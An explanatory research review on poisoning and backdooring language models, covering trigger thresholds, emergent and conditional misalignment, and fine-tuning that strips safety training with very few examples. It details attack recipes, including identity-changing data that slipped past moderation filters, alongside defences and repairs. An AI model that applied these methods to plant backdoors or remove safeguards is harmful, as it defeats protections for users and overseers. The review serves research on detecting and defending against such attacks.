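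Of the two figures for half-and-half data, the higher one is for instruction answers written by the original model. Unrelated data weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, as long as some matched data remains. For reward hacking, even ordinary instructions may help slightly.

The result depends on the trigger as well as the match. When the experimenters deleted the names from all the number lists, German replies fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some that had been above 90%.

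### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain all this with a small statistical model. Suppose each poisoned example shows an amount $\theta$ of the trait. The learner can attribute a part $t$ of it to the task (continuing number lists, say) and a part $g$ to the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so nothing in that data tells them apart. The clean data contains the task without the trait. Leaving out random noise, the learner picks the $t$ and $g$ that minimise

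$$n_p(\theta - t - g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because attaching a trait to a stronger feature takes less change, and the task is present throughout the prompt and reply, while the trigger is a single name.

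Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(\theta - t - g) = (a + q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g$$

Writing the unexplained part and $t$ in terms of $g$, and adding up the three parts of $\theta$, gives the share of the trait that ends up attached to the trigger:

$$L = \frac{g}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Clean examples enter only through $a + q\,n_c$. They add to the penalty for linking the trait to the task, which pushes the model to link it to the trigger instead.

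With the illustrative values $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. Unrelated clean data has $q = 0$, so adding it doesn't change $L$.

With plenty of similar clean data, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches a ceiling of $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the poison count. For 500 poisoned examples, the ceiling is 0.25. The formula therefore reduces to a count rule once there is enough clean data to determine which feature is responsible. This fits the German-switching experiments on GPT-3.5 fairly well, since their clean examples were questions in the same format and the threshold barely moved as the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

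The model is a sketch, and its constants are not estimates from data. It also gets some things wrong:

- For a training set of fixed size, it puts the peak at a poisoned fraction of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half when $q = 1$. The clean number lists differed from the poisoned ones in little but the name, yet the peak came at 30% to 35%, which would need a $q$ of only about 0.2 to 0.3.
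- It implies that poison alone never works, but Gemma learned from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.
- It has no batches, so it can't produce the failures at small batch sizes.
- It doesn't include the optimiser. With plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive method that most developers use, Gemma never answered in German at all.
- More data of both kinds should always help. In another experiment, in which the trait was misalignment, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%.

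Measurements inside the networks give some support to the model's central idea. An instruction to answer in German shifts a network's internal state by 736 units in a particular direction, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far training shifted it in that same direction. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units on prompts with the name and 51 on others, so the network had drifted slightly towards German nearly everywhere. After training on the mixture, the shift was 600 on prompts with the name and close to zero on others.

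All the language-model experiments here used two small models and mostly small adapters. Nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining, where a trigger's surroundings vary much more and the model might not confuse the trigger with the task. Even there, one probably can't always tell whether a batch of examples is harmless from the examples alone.

### Poisoned preference data

An older result, from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), is often cited as a case where the fraction decides the outcome. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly with the reward model. The simulated attacker was one of the people comparing answers, and wanted the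 language model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present.

Corrupting the reward model took a smaller fraction of poisoned data than corrupting the language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model normally preferred the harmless answer about 73% of the time. With 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, or 212 examples, this fell to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. The language model's backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

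Clarke and colleagues cite this as evidence that clean data can weaken poison, but the dataset always had about 42,500 examples, so the threshold could equally be a count of about 2,100 examples.

Rando and Tramèr concluded from one comparison that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. Two passes of reinforcement learning through data with 3% poison produced a working backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass at 5%, even though the two passes contained more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 versus 2,100). But the 3% dataset had only about 1,280 distinct poisoned prompts. If the number of distinct examples is what matters, a count rule would predict the same result.

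A better reason to expect reinforcement learning to need more poison is that the model must itself produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, whereas in fine-tuning the attacker supplies the answer. With few triggered prompts, the model may rarely produce one. This would explain a high threshold, but not whether the threshold is a count or a fraction.

### Hidden traits without a trigger

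The evidence that clean data dilutes poisoned data is stronger when there is no trigger. In the standard subliminal-learning set-up, a "teacher" model with some preference, such as a love of owls, writes number lists, and a student model trained on them shows the same preference with all users. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the transfer nearly disappears if 25% of the data comes from a teacher without the preference, even though the other 75% is still poisoned. This contrasts sharply with the 250-document result.

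The clean and poisoned lists answer the same kind of prompt, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two sources, so the student can only fit an average of the two teachers. A drop to three quarters of the original effect would be unsurprising, but the near-total loss suggests that the preference was barely strong enough to transfer even without the clean lists.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the written instruction that best explains a set of number lists. On mixtures of biased and unrelated data, the method identified the hidden trait whenever the mixture still changed the student model's behaviour.

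But the fraction alone can't determine the outcome for these traits either, because the outcome varies a great deal even when every example is poisoned. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. Adding more lists strengthened the transfer, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a rank-2 adapter. Making more passes over a small set did not have the same effect.

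So the number of different examples also matters for untriggered traits, at least when there is no clean data. In Clarke and colleagues' mixtures of poisoned and clean data, repeating examples came closer to matching the effect of using new ones. Ten passes through 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave about 72% to 77% German replies, and one pass through ten times as many lists gave 84%.

### Emergent misalignment

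Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experiments on emergent misalignment don't train the model on the broad behaviour, and they usually don't use a trigger.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. Because every dataset was the same size, these thresholds could equally be counts of 1,500 and 4,500 examples, far more than most backdoors need. Wang and colleagues note that 25% is not a lower bound for poisoning in general.

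They also measured a feature inside the model that is active on text by morally dubious characters. It became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, well below the fraction at which the model's answers showed any problem.

Clean data also reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones, and its misalignment score fell to about 0.1%. Correct health advice, which has no obvious connection to code, worked nearly as well. Small amounts of corrective data can also work against planted backdoors, but only if someone knows which behaviour to correct.

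Poisoned examples also differ in how strongly they affect the model, which neither their number nor their fraction reflects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice (2026)* reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed.

#### Misalignment that clean data only hides

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that dilution may only confine the misalignment to certain prompts, which would make these results less reassuring. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On normal questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

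The results were very different when an instruction asked for the answer in a code-like format. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. For GPT-4o, raising the fraction from 20% to 90% made little difference once the cue was present. The clean data had in effect created an unplanned trigger from whatever distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. Fine-tuning afterwards on 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the problem.

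The kind of clean data probably explains why 10% was enough here, while OpenAI's mixtures with 25% correct code still produced some misalignment, since ordinary conversations resemble the test questions and secure code doesn't. The two studies also judged the answers differently, so the comparison is loose.

A deliberate trigger makes the behaviour even less sensitive to dilution. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment (2026)*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmful medical answers with a trigger was misaligned on 22.8% of triggered prompts with no benign data and 18.5% at the highest benign setting. The paper labels that setting "100%", which must be relative to the harmful data, since a purely benign dataset would not have produced this misalignment. Without the trigger, the rate never passed 0.5%. It was zero with no benign data, so this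 model tied the behaviour to the trigger without needing benign examples for contrast, unlike the models trained on number lists.

When a behaviour spreads beyond its trigger, a small amount of clean data can limit the spread. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports substantially less leakage with as little as 1% unique safe data, provided the training repeats it often. Repetition seems to work here, although it didn't in the subliminal experiments.

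### The same poison with and without a trigger

Comparisons between studies are of limited use because the studies differ in nearly everything. The cleanest comparison is in an appendix to Clarke and colleagues' paper, which used risky financial advice as the poison. This is ordinary emergent-misalignment data, which causes misalignment without any clean examples. Each model in the table trained on 1,500 pieces of bad advice. The untrained model's rate was 4.8%.

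| Trigger on the bad advice | Clean examples added | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | – | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| No | 30,000 | – | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| Yes | 30,000 | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

Adding 30,000 general instructions eliminated the effect of the poison when there was no trigger, but with a trigger, the poison still affected around half of all answers. Each row had only two runs, but the gaps are much wider than the differences between runs. The trigger was itself an instruction to be malicious, which may have made the association unusually easy to learn. In a similar test with 6,000 pieces of advice and a meaningless tag as the trigger, the poison still affected 38.7% to 43.5% of answers.

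The count rule seems to hold for behaviours tied to something that clean data rarely contains, while clean examples can counteract behaviours meant to show up everywhere. The clean data in this experiment was not about finance, but it resembled the general questions in the test, which was evidently enough to counteract the behaviour. Clean data counteracts an untriggered behaviour when it covers the situations where the behaviour would appear, whether or not it looks like the poison.

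The second half of this pattern is less certain than the first. Most studies of untriggered poison kept the dataset at one size, and those that added clean data to a fixed amount of poison tried only a few amounts of clean data. They show that adding clean data weakens the poison's effect, but not whether the poison needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the clean data, as it would if only the fraction mattered, or more slowly.

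## Experiments in which a few examples undo safety training

Ordinary instructions cancelled the effect of untriggered bad financial advice, but ordinary data protects much less against examples that train a model to comply with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on ten such examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and some everyday datasets weaken refusals without containing any harmful examples.

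### What safety training adds and harmful fine-tuning removes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 dangerous requests to the pretrained versions of two open models and to the versions their developers had trained for safety. Meta's pretrained Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the safety-trained version gave none. For Google's Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. Safety training is the part of post-training that produces this difference, using examples of refusals and rewards for safe answers.

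Harmful fine-tuning reverses safety training. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger, and the change appears on every prompt, so anyone who tests the model with a few dangerous requests will notice. Unlike a data poisoner, the person responsible usually fine-tunes the model themselves, either on a downloaded open model or through a company's fine-tuning service. They therefore choose all the training examples and don't have to hide a few bad ones among other people's data.

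### The 2023 study

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then tested the models on 330 dangerous requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

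| Fine-tuning data | Passes | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
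| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 1 | – | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Llama was fine-tuned on ten examples for five passes with a batch size of ten, which took five gradient steps in total. The models' developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

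The identity-changing examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model that it was a different assistant, one that puts obedience first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes through the examples, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Every test included the instruction describing the new identity. The original models refused under the same instruction, so the fine-tuning clearly weakened their safety training, but the figures don't show how the fine-tuned models would have behaved without the instruction. In that respect, this result is closer to a backdoor than the others are.

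The ordinary datasets caused smaller but substantial losses of safety. Neither the number nor the fraction of harmful examples can explain these losses, since both were zero. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes through the data did not always.

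### Newer models

Other early studies used similar numbers of examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one that removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples while keeping its other abilities, and another that did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples.

Later models have been no harder to change. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several of them on 100 harmful examples. This raised the share of dangerous requests that the models answered harmfully from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral-7B, from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 0% to 96.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

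Benign fine-tuning also weakens refusals. When the same team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on database queries alone, the rate rose from 0% to 12.4%. Training on summaries of everyday conversations raised it from 1.5% to 30.9% for Llama and from 23.6% to 45.2% for Mistral. School mathematics problems raised it by only 2 to 6 percentage points on the three open models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning affects larger models too. After one pass through Dolly, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.30 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.20 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.22 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

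Microsoft (2026) used a single prompt, the fewest examples anyone has reported, to remove the safety training of 15 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and several reasoning models. The prompt was fairly mild and did not mention violence or crime, but GPT-OSS-20B became more permissive in every category of a standard safety test.

Microsoft used reinforcement learning on one prompt, repeatedly updating the model based on a second model's scores for many different answers. This differs from training on one example because the scoring model supplied most of the information about what to learn, which a count of prompts leaves out. The result still shows that the model can generalise from one narrow request to nearly all the others.

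### How fine-tuning services have responded

OpenAI was already screening customers' fine-tuning data in 2023, but its filter did not catch any of the 100 harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and tried other filters on the same data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the harmful answers. Two other common tools did no better on the requests and flagged 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score, so a more capable filter could have caught them. None of the filters flagged the identity-changing examples, so an attacker can also get past a filter with data that looks harmless.

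*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that OpenAI also screens GPT-4o fine-tuning data for explicitly harmful examples. The later GPT-4.1 result suggests that the screening still let such data through, at least in the researchers' own tests. Even a perfect filter for harmful text would not help with Alpaca or Dolly, which people use for legitimate reasons.

For this reason, the advice has moved towards checking the finished model. Microsoft recommends that teams run safety evaluations alongside capability tests whenever they adapt a model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had proposed this in 2023, and had also suggested that fine-tuning services could add compulsory safety examples to every customer's data.

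### What a handful of examples shows

The finding that ten examples are enough is weak evidence for the count rule over a fixed-fraction rule, because every training example in those runs was harmful. The poison fraction was 100% whether there were 10, 50 or 100 examples, so a fixed-fraction rule with any threshold up to 100% would also fit these results.

The runs provide a little evidence that the fraction is not the only factor. With the fraction fixed at 100%, the rate for Llama rose from 50.0% with 10 examples to about 80% with 50. But five passes through 50 examples take 25 gradient steps, compared with five for 10 examples, so the extra training may matter more than the extra examples.

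Research on defences also tends not to separate count from fraction, because it typically varies a "harmful ratio" in a dataset of fixed size. In *Panacea*, for instance, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples into mathematics problems and fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2 7B on the result. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 5.2% of dangerous requests after clean fine-tuning, 27.5% with 5% harmful data, 45.8% with 10% and 67.0% with 20%. If each dataset had 1,000 examples, the three harmful mixtures contained 50, 100 and 200 harmful ones. *GradShield* (2026) also varies the harmful share, from 10% to 90% of 1,000 examples. At 90%, its defence cut the attack success rate from 97% to 25%, but this does not show whether adding more benign data would have helped.

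The source of the harmful data can matter more than the ratio. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained the undefended model with harmful examples from one of two collections, then tested it on a separate set of dangerous requests. At a ratio of 5%, the model gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the requests after training with the first collection and 74.6% after training with the second. Even at a ratio of 20%, the first collection led to harmful answers on only 48.7% of the requests.

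### Varying harmful and benign examples separately

For models without a trigger, Zhang, He and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their fraction. They fine-tuned on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, either alone or mixed with benign data for a particular task. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully after fine-tuning.

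| Harmful examples | Alone | With database queries | With mathematics problems | With conversation summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% (no fine-tuning) | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 96.7% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| 500 | 98.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The benign data gave essentially no protection, and results for Mistral and Qwen were similar. The models learned from the benign data, since they scored about the same on the benign tasks with and without the harmful examples. The paper does not state how many benign examples went into each mixture. The full datasets have more than 70,000 database queries, about 7,500 mathematics problems and 16,000 conversations. If the team used all of them, 100 harmful examples would be 0.14% of the database mixture, 1.3% of the mathematics mixture and 0.6% of the conversation mixture.

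The main weakness is that nearly every figure is close to 100%. If benign data had doubled the number of harmful examples needed, for example from 20 to 40, an experiment that started at 100 harmful examples could not have detected it. A proper test would use 5 to 50 harmful examples and several sizes of benign dataset.

The ordinary instructions that cancelled the effect of the financial advice resembled the test questions, but this benign data does not. Database queries and mathematics problems contain no dangerous requests, so they never show the model refusing one. If anything, every benign example teaches the model to do as the user asks, which would explain why these datasets weaken refusals on their own.

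#### Safety examples protect where ordinary data does not

Refusals mixed into the fine-tuning data work directly against the harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added different numbers of dangerous requests with safe answers to three fixed fine-tuning sets for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate with no safety examples | Harmfulness rate after adding safety examples |
|---|---|---|
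| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50, 23.0% with 100 |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 87.3% | 43.3% with 3, 40.0% with 5, 13.0% with 10 |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, 22.1% with 1,000 |

The number of harmful examples alone doesn't determine the outcome. Ten safety examples did much more against ten identity-changing examples than against 100 harmful ones, and when safety and attack examples were equal in number, the rate was 13% for one attack and 23% for the other. This is weak evidence for a rule based on the ratio of refusals to harmful examples, because the two attacks also differ in content and number of passes. The added examples never brought the model back to its original rate.

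#### A ratio in the weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, varied the size of the dataset and the harmful ratio independently. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50, 100 or 200 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%, always for 100 gradient steps. They did not measure answers in this experiment. They compared the change in each model's parameters with the average changes from purely harmful and purely harmless training, found the mixture of the two that fitted best, and calculated

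$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

where $\gamma_C$ is the weight on the harmful average and $\gamma_N$ the weight on the harmless one. The harmful ratio explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this score, while the number of harmful examples explained 61% to 76%.

This apparent evidence for the fraction is largely a result of the experiment's design. The score is itself a proportion, so benign training lowers it by adding to the denominator. The number of training steps was also fixed. With batches of 16, every model saw 1,600 examples, counting repeats. If 20% of the data was harmful, 320 of those were harmful, whether the model saw 10 different harmful examples 32 times each or 40 examples 8 times each. The fraction therefore determined the amount of harmful training. When a developer instead makes a fixed number of passes through the data, adding benign examples lengthens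 training without changing the amount of harmful training.

The experiment suggests that repeating a few harmful examples changes the weights in much the same way as using more examples. In separate tests on 300 models, the score rose with the success rate of attacks, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.93, so it gives some information about behaviour.

#### Benign examples that do the most damage

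*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that when models were fine-tuned on the benign examples in the Dolly dataset that were most damaging to safety, harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then gradually fell as more were added. The paper attributes the decline to larger selections containing more material unrelated to harmfulness. Since a filter chose the examples, the later ones were probably also less damaging individually. Either way, the number of examples predicts the damage poorly when the examples differ this much.

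### Refusal in the first few tokens

Five gradient steps can undo safety training on thousands of examples or more. The main explanation, from Qi, Panda and colleagues, is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Safety-trained models begin most refusals with one of a few phrases. On the 330 dangerous requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These openings reduce harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When the *pretrained* Llama was forced to begin its reply with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Models learn from pretraining text that people who start by declining seldom go on to help.

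To see where in the reply the two versions of a model differ, Qi, Panda and colleagues took 330 harmful answers and compared the models' predictions at each token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

in which $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models give to $y$ as the next token. It is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the pretrained one would.

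The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product, which shows why a change at the start can be enough:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Safety training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and little in the training pushes the second factor down. People writing example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised. As a result, anything that restores the first factor also restores the harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

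#### What fine-tuning changes first

Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to change a model's predictions most for the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked each token position separately. The error was largest on the first few tokens because the model had learned not to produce them. A larger error means a larger gradient, so predictions for those tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

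They then tested the explanation by protecting the first tokens. Their modified objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at position $t$ by a weight, which can be written as

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the training token, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start, $r_t = 1$ and the weight is 1, so training proceeds normally. As the model moves towards a token that the original thought unlikely, the weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. The experimenters set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token had become ten times as probable as before, the weight would be about 0.02 at the second token and 0.89 at the tenth.

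With this objective, 100 harmful examples raised Llama's attack success rate only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's rate was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. The objective also reduced the harm from benign data. After training on conversation summaries, Llama's attack success rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary fine-tuning. The models learned most benign tasks about as well as they did under ordinary fine-tuning, though Llama's score on mathematics problems fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

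### Objections to the first-tokens account

The account explains well why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But several results suggest the account is incomplete.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. This made the safety training deeper, so that it affected more than the first few tokens of a reply. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on benign data. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on it, although the success rate was lower in several cases. This suggests that shallowness is not the only reason safety training is fragile.

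Protecting the first tokens also worked less well when Wang, Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 7B. With 10% harmful data from one collection, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 17.7% to 12.1%. With 10% from the other, the rate was 86.4% with the protection and 84.8% without. This is not a failed replication, because the model, training settings and test requests differ from those in the original paper, but a defence whose effect depends so much on the source of the harmful data is unreliable.

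Compliance can also start after the first token. In some runs by Zhang, He and colleagues, fine-tuned models opened with a safe-sounding phrase and then answered anyway, with success rates of 96% to 100%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Kazdan and colleagues (2026), who also describe fine-tuning attacks that bypass safety mechanisms at the level of tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state become easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer, when they are read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. So the model seems to represent the harm internally well beyond the first tokens but does not act on it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* traces part of the problem to the mechanism that produces harmful text. After benign fine-tuning on Dolly, pruned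 models (with some weights removed) were less harmful than unpruned ones, by 88% for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 32% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

These findings are compatible with a weaker version of the account, in which fine-tuning undoes a refusal most quickly by changing the first tokens but can also do so through later tokens.

### Restoring refusals with a few examples

A few examples may also be enough to restore refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues took models they had damaged with harmful fine-tuning and trained them for ten passes on a single example, a dangerous request paired with a refusal. They used an optimisation method to select this example from 256 candidates. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the smallest number that OpenAI's service accepts.

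| Model | Harmful answers originally | After 100 harmful examples | After the safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair took a minute or two of computing time and left scores on the benign tasks almost unchanged. It worked about as well after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. Versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. The number of examples needed to restore safety training, like the number needed to undo it, does not seem to depend much on how much opposite training came before.

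The same team explains this using the gradient of the safety example, a set of large matrices that specify how to change each parameter. Any matrix can be split into a sum of very simple matrices, ordered by size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest accounted for 92% of the gradient's total (measured by squared size), and for the other models 86% to 95%. The gradient from one general refusal also pointed in much the same directions as the average over the whole candidate set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete. More refusals would therefore mostly repeat the same correction. These directions were nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradient, which may also be why so few harmful examples are needed to undo safety training.

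They also prove that, if the training loss has a similarly simple shape, the number of steps needed depends on the number of important directions, not the number of parameters. The proof covers how quickly a model fits the safety example, while the evidence that the model then refuses *other* dangerous requests comes from experiments.

#### Where the repair falls short

The repair returns a model roughly to its starting point, so Mistral still answered about one dangerous request in six afterward. The choice of example also matters. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0% to 0.3% of dangerous requests after repair with general refusals, but 16.4% after repair with a refusal about malware and 15.2% with one about personal financial advice. Adding more safety examples improved safety little further and noticeably reduced performance on the benign task.

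A model might also recover by refusing too much. When the researchers applied too strong a safety correction directly to the weights, the model began to reject harmless requests. For the single-example correction, they tested usefulness on database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge. None of these tests is designed to catch a model that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous. Llama's fall to 0.0%, below its original 1.5%, is consistent with the model having become slightly more cautious.

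Timing probably explains why one example did better here than 100 did in the 2023 experiments. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed their safety examples with the harmful data, which counteracted them throughout training. Zhang, He and colleagues applied their single example after the harmful training, when nothing opposed it. Further fine-tuning could undo the repair for the same reason, but they don't report testing this. The single example also removed the response to a trigger in models with a compliance backdoor, but in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors that had seemed gone came back after further training.

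Defences that work without a safety example at the end have had more modest results. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that adding random noise to a damaged model's weights restored some of its refusals but hurt its accuracy. Their method, which calculates a more targeted change to the weights, cut the rate of harmful answers from 67.0% to 34.8% when 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Two methods that prepare the model before fine-tuning left harmful-answer rates of 54% and 55%, and a third did slightly worse than no defence. Preparing the model helped less as the number of fine-tuning steps increased.

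All of these repairs also need someone willing to carry them out. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add a refusal at the end of every customer's job and test the result before releasing it. It can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the person who removed the refusals can leave out the repair.

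## Theories of why the count can matter more than the fraction

No theory yet derives a near-constant poison count from how language models train. Researchers have offered an informal argument about rare triggers, derived a few exact results for much simpler models, and fitted formulas to existing experimental results. The informal argument explains most of the pattern.

### The rare-trigger argument

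Suppose the trigger never occurs in the clean data. The clean documents still teach the model to write sensibly, and the model will do so on triggered prompts until it learns otherwise. But training on those documents doesn't penalise the model for learning to behave differently when the trigger is present. Every training document that contains the trigger comes from the attacker, so the poison fraction among those documents is 100%, whether the whole corpus has 6 billion tokens or 33 trillion.

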